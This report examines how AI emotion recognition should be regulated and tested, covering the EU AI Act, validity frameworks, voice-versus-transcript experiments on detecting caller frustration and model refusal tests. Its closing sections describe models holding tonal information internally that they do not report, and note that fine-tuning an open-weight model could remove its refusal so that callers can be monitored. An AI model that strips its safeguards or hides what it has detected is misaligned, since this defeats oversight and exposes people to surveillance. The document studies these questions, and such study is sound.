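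The depression screen is the best candidate for approval after validation. Raji and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration's guidelines for AI in medical devices already strongly emphasize performance. They also describe a model meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it before outside researchers found that it transferred poorly to other hospitals. Approval should therefore cover only a particular kind of patient and clinic, and the vendor should have to test the screen again before selling it elsewhere.

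Screening should also require the patient's consent. Wong and colleagues cite a survey in which only 49% of people seeking help supported the use of tools that predict mental health risks. Doctors can't assume that a patient wants to be screened, but patients who dislike the idea shouldn't decide for everyone else.

The crowd alert is the hardest of the three to regulate. People in a crowd cannot meaningfully consent to it, and a ban at work and in education would not cover it. Approval would require evidence, but ordinary police use would produce misleading results. If officers put on riot gear after an alert and provoke a fight by doing so, the alert may appear correct. A fair trial would record the alerts without showing them to the officers, then check whether violence followed. Until a vendor has done that, the figures above support forbidding the alert. Even a successful trial would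 not show whether people would still feel free to protest under such cameras. Police could get part of the benefit from software that counts people or detects thrown objects, without inferring what anyone feels.

Liability works best as a supplement to the other designs. Raji and colleagues explain that under American product liability law, an injured person can sue without having bought or used the product. That could help a demonstrator or an employee whom advertising law does not protect. But they report that, as of 2022, defective software had never led to a product liability verdict. A claimant would also have to know that the software existed and prove that it caused the harm.

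### Changing the law when the evidence changes

A law that rests on scientific doubt should be open to revision when the doubt shrinks. The AI Act's review clause, *Article 112*, requires the European Commission to consider every year whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need changing. The Commission must also carry out a broader evaluation by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that.

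The first broad evaluation will come too early to reveal much about emotion recognition. The duties for most high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027, eight months before the evaluation is due, and older products will still be in their grace period. The next evaluation is due in 2032.

The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list on its own, within limits, but only Parliament and the member states' governments can change the bans. They can act quickly when they agree, as they did in 2026 over sexual images made without consent. Lifting or narrowing a ban would probably be harder than adding one, because few voters would demand it and employers can't lawfully gather evidence by running the banned software on their staff.

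The review clause also does not specify how accurate an emotion recognition system would have to be before lawmakers reconsidered. Lawmakers could set such a standard for uses they forbid mainly because of scientific doubt. For example, they could forbid crowd alerts for five years but let a vendor apply for permission sooner if an independent trial showed that its alerts reliably came before violence. After five years, the ban would lapse unless lawmakers renewed it, so they would have to look at the evidence again.

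That approach would be a mistake for mood scores, because an accurate score would intrude more than an inaccurate one. There would be reason to reconsider that ban if evidence showed that employees could refuse the scores without suffering for it and that some wanted them anyway.

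## How should a claim that a model perceives emotion be tested?

If a regulator requires proof that depression screens or crowd alerts work before approving them, it has to decide what counts as proof. An accuracy figure isn't enough by itself, since most benchmark scores measure agreement with raters. Social scientists have faced a similar problem for much longer, because they often measure things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence.

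### Seven kinds of validity

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies the social scientists' methods to software. One example is a type of model that rates teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. A respected New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching can hardly have changed that much, so the model seems to lack test-retest reliability. Psychologists outside the debate about faces usually mean this kind of reliability when they use the word.

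A consistent measurement can still measure the wrong thing, so Jacobs and Wallach also describe seven kinds of validity. The table applies them to software that is supposed to detect frustration.

| Kind of validity | Question for a frustration detector |
| --- | --- |
| Face | Do the results look plausible to someone who listens to the calls? |
| Content | Has the vendor defined frustration, and does the software use the signals that belong to it and no others? |
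| Convergent | Do the scores agree with other well-tested measures of frustration? |
| Discriminant | Do the scores stay the same when only something else changes, such as the caller's accent? |
| Predictive | Do the scores predict things that frustration should affect, such as hanging up? |
| Hypothesis | Do the scores fit what researchers expect, for example by rising after repeated misunderstandings? |
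| Consequential | What happens to callers and staff when a company uses the scores? |

The psychologists' dispute matters most for content validity. Jacobs and Wallach ask that whoever does the measuring state which definition they are using. They do not require everyone to agree on a definition first, since that would rule out measuring anything contested. A company can therefore test a frustration detector before psychologists agree on what emotions are, as long as it uses the same definition in the test and in its marketing.

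Convergent validity, the agreement between different measures of the same thing, can be misleading. Jacobs and Wallach point out that two programs that predict crime from arrest records will probably agree, because both predict arrests rather than crimes. Two anger detectors trained on raters' labels would likewise agree because both learn to reproduce those labels, even if the raters were wrong.

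### How often benchmark makers provide this evidence

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed benchmarks for language models. A keyword search and then a language model narrowed 46,114 papers from leading conferences to 522. Twenty-nine experts checked these and reviewed the 445 that qualified.

Of the 445 papers, 78% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, 32% included a human baseline, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

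The reviewers' judgments were not perfectly consistent, with an average kappa of .52 on the 46 papers that the team reviewed twice. The review also left out benchmarks that need audio or video, so the percentages may not hold for tests of voices. But Wong and colleagues found that speech researchers mostly test on actors, which suggests that real-world tasks are scarce in speech research too.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, including defining the phenomenon, measuring only it, choosing representative test items and checking whether the model saw them in training.

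### Making the claim specific

Suppose a vendor claims that its model "detects frustration in callers' voices". "Detects frustration" could refer to what the caller feels or how she sounds to others. "In callers' voices" could mean that the model uses her tone, or only that it reads a transcript of what she said.

To make the claim testable, the vendor would need to specify the callers, the language, the kind of call and what "frustration" means. It would also need to specify whether the model judges a whole call or a single turn (what one person says before the other speaks). The vendor should name the exact model version and prompt, and decide what result would count as failure before seeing any results.

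*Does the Voice Matter?* (Michael, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) tested five multimodal models on phone calls between patients and an eye service's automated follow-up assistant. The test began with 150 turns from six calls, half of which listeners had labelled frustrated, and later expanded to 714 turns from 30 calls.

### Who decides whether a caller was frustrated?

The caller's own report is the most direct evidence of what she felt, but it has weaknesses. She may have forgotten by the time someone asks, or be too polite to admit she was annoyed. The question may also make her decide that she was annoyed. Callers who hang up angrily never reach the survey, so the data may leave out the most frustrated people.

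Self-reports can also differ greatly from observers' labels. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025), 179 people wrote to what they thought was a customer service chatbot but was really a person. Afterwards, participants labelled the emotions in their first conversation, and three observers labelled the same messages. Agreement between participants and observers averaged .21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When either the participant or an observer labelled a message "anger", both did so only 23% of the time, and for "annoyance" the figure was 15%. Observers often missed fear and relief.

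These were written messages about scenarios the researchers had supplied, so hearing real callers might have helped the observers. The disagreement also doesn't show who was wrong. A vendor could get better self-reports by playing short parts of the call back to the caller soon afterwards and asking what she felt at each point.

Observers' labels are easier to collect and often more consistent, but they record perceived emotion. Pairs of Michael's three listeners agreed with a kappa of .67 to .78, and all three agreed on 75% of one-word turns.

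Comparing a model's warnings with what callers do later avoids relying on anyone's opinion of how they felt, but behaviour is an imperfect sign of emotion. A frustrated patient may stay on the line because she needs treatment, and a calm one may hang up because her bus has arrived. The vendor should also hide the warnings from staff during the test, so that staff don't respond to them and change what callers do.

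Since each measure has different faults, a good test would collect all three for the same calls.

### Is the model using the voice or the words?

A caller who says "I've told you this three times" is probably frustrated, and a model can infer that from the words alone. To claim that a model detects frustration in the voice, a vendor needs to show that the model identifies frustration more accurately from the recording than from a transcript.

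Models that hear speech often detect emotion no better than systems that only read a transcript. In *AHELM* (2025), a set of tests for models that accept audio, transcript-only systems ranked second to fourth at detecting emotion. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that when the words were neutral and models had to rely on the voice, five models identified the emotion from audio just 17% to 35% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

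Many turns in real calls contain few words from which to judge emotion. About 59% of the patients' turns in Michael's calls were one or two words, compared with 13% in IEMOCAP, a popular set of actors' recordings. Two patients said "Some of the time" when asked similar questions, and listeners judged one frustrated and the other not.

The 30 calls had 317 one-word turns, 39 of them frustrated. Given transcripts, every model caught only three or four of the 39. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 23 when it was given the audio and the prompt told it to pay attention to delivery. It also wrongly flagged 77 other turns, so 23% of its flags were right, compared with the 12% of all one-word turns that were frustrated. Its flags therefore carried some information about how patients sounded, but were a weak basis for action.

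Across turns of all lengths, audio raised the accuracy of the two Gemini 2.5 models by three percentage points, with a margin of error from a one-point loss to a 7.5-point gain. When Michael and colleagues gave the models the same instructions for audio and transcripts, the gain disappeared, and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught only 4 of the 39 one-word turns. A test result therefore applies only to the prompt the tester used.

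Michael and colleagues also built a program whose only input was the number of words in each turn. It scored 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. A vendor whose model can't outscore such a program has not shown that the model perceives emotion.

### Ruling out other cues

A model may also respond to features of the audio unrelated to frustration. Michael and colleagues tested one of these, phone sound quality, by making actors' recordings sound like phone calls. One model's accuracy fell from 83% to 82%, and another's rose from 80% to 83%. Phone sound quality is therefore unlikely to explain why the models did worse on real calls than on acted speech.

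Accent is harder to simulate, but a tester can hold it constant. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) compares recordings of the same speaker saying the same or nearly the same words in different tones. A model that judges frustration by accent alone would give both recordings the same score. The paper also warns that some models' training data includes widely used emotion recordings, so a vendor should test on new recordings.

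Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, separated words from tone more thoroughly. They made four synthetic recordings of each of 353 tasks, pairing neutral and frustrated wording with neutral and frustrated voices. They told eight models to ignore the words and judge only the tone. Frustrated wording still made the models 41 to 75 percentage points more likely to report frustration, while a frustrated voice added at most 3.4 points.

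The vendor also needs recordings of people in states other than frustration. If scores rise as much for patients who are in pain or hurrying as for frustrated ones, the product may be detecting distress or arousal. The test should also include calm callers who are hoarse or hard of hearing.

### New callers and new versions

A model that works on one set of calls may fail on another. Michael and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the 30 calls and tested them on patients left out of training. One classifier caught 15 of the 21 frustrated one-word turns in the original six calls but none of the 18 in the other 24 calls. A vendor that tested only the original six would have missed this failure. The reason for the drop is unclear because the two sets differed in how many people labelled them and how common frustration was.

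Updating the model can also invalidate earlier test results. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a successor to the Gemini 2.5 models, read transcripts about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash but caught only 4 of the 39 one-word turns from audio. A company that upgraded without repeating the test could unknowingly lose an ability it was paying for.

Results for each group of callers need enough people to mean something. If a vendor tests 30 calm callers with a speech impairment and the model wrongly flags none of them, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 10%. (At a rate of 10%, the chance of no false alarms among 30 people is .9³⁰, or about 4%.)

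### Calibration and abstention

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The caller should be frustrated in about 70% of the turns to which the model gives a 70% chance of frustration. The vendor has to check this against the measure of emotion it advertises, because a model can be well calibrated to listeners' opinions but not to what callers report.

Calibration also depends on the base rate. Half of the turns in Michael's first sample were frustrated, but only 11.5% of those in the 24 added calls were. If nothing else changes, a score that means 70% in the first sample means much less in the second:

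odds of frustration = (70 ÷ 30) × (11.5 ÷ 88.5) ≈ 0.30

probability of frustration = 0.30 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 23%

A model should also be able to abstain when it is uncertain. Michael and colleagues approximated this by counting a turn as safely "not frustrated" only if both Gemini 2.5 models labeled it that way on all three attempts. From transcripts, the models cleared 578 of the 714 turns, but the caller was frustrated in 75 of those (13.0%). From audio, they cleared 333 turns and missed frustration in 23 (6.9%), but left 381 turns for a person to check, compared with 136 from transcripts. A vendor should therefore report how often its model abstains along with its error rate, and whether it abstains more often for some groups of callers.

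### Which result supports which claim?

| Claim | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- |
| The caller's voice changed | The scores match measured changes in loudness, pitch or speed, after allowing for the phone line |
| She sounds frustrated | The model matches new listeners' judgments and does better with audio than with a transcript |
| She feels frustrated | The model matches callers' own reports, including on turns where listeners disagree with the caller |
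| She will complain or hang up | The scores predict what callers do in new calls when staff can't see the warnings |

Michael's results modestly support the second claim for two models under one prompt. They do not support the third, because nobody asked the patients what they felt. An assessor checking whether a product conforms with the AI Act could use this table to see whether an accuracy figure applies to the claim in the vendor's instructions.

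### Measuring a feeling nobody can observe

Researchers can estimate how well a model tracks a hidden state by comparing several imperfect measures of it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the simplest method, a latent factor model, which treats each score as a mixture of a hidden quantity and error. If the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two measures equals the product of their correlations with the hidden quantity.

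Let a, b and c be the strengths for self-reports, listeners and hanging up. With invented correlations:

a × b = .30 (self-reports and listeners)

a × c = .24 (self-reports and hanging up)

b × c = .20 (listeners and hanging up)

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives a² = .36, so a is .6, b is .5 and c is .4. Self-reports are the best of the three measures, though far from perfect.

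Suppose a frustration detector correlates at .30 with self-reports, .45 with listeners and .20 with hanging up. Dividing these figures by a, b and c respectively gives estimates of .5, .9 and .5 for how well it tracks the hidden state. The estimate from listeners is much higher than the other two, which suggests that the detector has also learned habits that listeners share, such as hearing a particular accent as frustrated. A vendor that tested it only against listeners would greatly overestimate how well it tracks the feeling.

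The calculation fails if the errors are related. For example, a caller who swore might sound more frustrated to listeners than she was, and might also remember being more frustrated than she was. The hidden quantity might be general distress rather than frustration. Testing other states and adding more measures can expose some of these problems, but the result always depends on assumptions that someone could reasonably reject.

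Inoshita is more pessimistic about readings of a single person. He defines an emotion's "meaning" as the spread of labels that a whole population of raters would give, and shows that small panels make this spread look narrower than it is. If 60% of the population would say "frustrated" and 40% "tired", there is a 48% chance that two randomly chosen raters disagree (1 − .6² − .4²). Applying the same formula to the shares in a panel of five gives only 38% on average. With more than 20 labels to choose from, five raters leave most labels without a vote.

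This is a useful warning about small panels, but the spread can still be measured. Multiplying the five-rater estimate by 5/4 removes the bias on average, and a company could pay 200 people to rate each of a few hundred test clips. The labels would still record only perceived emotion.

Inoshita considers the objection that software need only be right about groups, and replies that many products act on individuals, for example by changing how a chatbot answers one user. That is a good answer for a call centre that flags particular callers, but not for one that only wants to know whether frustration fell after it shortened its queues.

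Inoshita also expects models to be confident about some clips that raters disagree on, but leaves measuring this to future work. A vendor could measure it by having a large panel rate its test clips and checking the model's confidence on the clips with the most disagreement.

### Sexual orientation in dating photos

The same problems arise with other traits. *Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate Than Humans* (Wang and Kosinski, 2018) tested whether software could tell people's sexual orientation from photographs on an American dating site. Shown one photograph each of a gay man and a straight man, the software picked out the gay man 81% of the time. For women, it was right 74% of the time. Human judges were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women.

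Wang and Kosinski's reference labels were better than those in most emotion research, because they came from what people on a dating site said they were looking for. The dispute was about what the software had detected. Wang and Kosinski thought the results fitted a theory that prenatal hormones affect both sexual orientation and face shape.

Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov (2018) offered a simpler explanation in *Do Algorithms Reveal Sexual Orientation or Just Expose Our Stereotypes?* They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that gay and straight people differed on average in features such as makeup, glasses and facial hair. They also argued that straight men photograph themselves from below more often than gay men do, which makes the jaw look larger. Answers to a few yes-or-no questions about appearance predicted sexual orientation nearly as well as the software did.

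Leuner (2019) tested these explanations in *A Replication Study*, using 20,910 photographs from dating sites. His models' predictions did not change when people changed their makeup, glasses, facial hair or camera angle, which counts against the simplest version of the criticism. But a model that saw only heavily blurred faces was still right 63% of the time for men and 72% for women, so much of the information came from brightness and colour. He did not settle how much came from the face itself and how much from grooming and lifestyle.

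A frustration detector could also score well without detecting frustration. If frustrated customers mostly rang from the street, for example, it could learn to recognise traffic noise. It would then wrongly label a calm customer who rang from a bus stop as frustrated.

### What developers test

Developers of general-purpose models have mostly tested whether a model declines to make unsupported inferences. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report on a model that accepts speech, describes one such test. It uses "ungrounded inference" to mean a conclusion about a speaker that the recording cannot support, such as their intelligence, religion or criminal history. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for such conclusions but to answer cautiously about audible traits, such as an accent. The share of correct responses rose from 60% in an early version to 84% in the released one.

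The card's list of ungrounded inferences did not include emotion. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, it even showed the model describing a presenter's mood from a selfie. OpenAI later ran similar refusal tests with photographs, including on its o3 and o4-mini models in 2025. In October 2025 it revised its usage policies to bar customers from inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, much as the AI Act does.

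Refusal tests are useful because a refused request produces no label for a manager to act on. But the 84% figure measures how often GPT-4o followed OpenAI's policy, not how accurate the model would have been if it had answered.

### Does a refusal mean the model can't tell?

A model that declines to name a caller's emotion may be following a policy, may lack the relevant information, or may have detected that information without using it in its answer. Luo and colleagues found signs of the last of these in models that did answer but reported no frustration.

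When the words were neutral, each of the eight models called the frustrated voice "frustrated" in at most 3.1% of recordings. Human listeners judged excerpts from these recordings correctly 65% of the time, so the difference was audible but subtle. Seven of the eight models recognised strongly acted anger in at least 73% of clips, so a general policy against naming emotions is unlikely to explain the low rates.

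The researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a particular kind of information in a model's internal activity, on the two models whose weights are public. Given two recordings of the same task in the same speaker's voice, the probe picked the frustrated one 67% of the time for one model and 69% for the other. When the probe was applied at the point where the models produced their answers, these figures fell to 61% and 54%, and the 54% was no better than chance. So the models' internal activity contained information about the difference in tone, but this was largely lost before they answered.

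This does not show that either model detected frustration. A probe that used only 18 simple acoustic features did about as well, so much of what the models registered may have been pitch, loudness or speed. The voices were also synthetic, so there was no real emotion to detect.

A voice can also affect a model's answers even when the model reports nothing unusual about it. One of the eight, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, answered questions with 7.7 percentage points higher accuracy when the voice sounded frustrated, though it almost never labeled that voice as frustrated.

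A tester can check whether a model refuses because of policy or inability by rephrasing the question or asking which of two recordings sounds more frustrated. If the model still refuses and its weights are public, the tester can use a probe or train the model briefly on the task. The training check matters most for models that anyone can download, because a company could use the same training to remove the refusal and monitor its callers.
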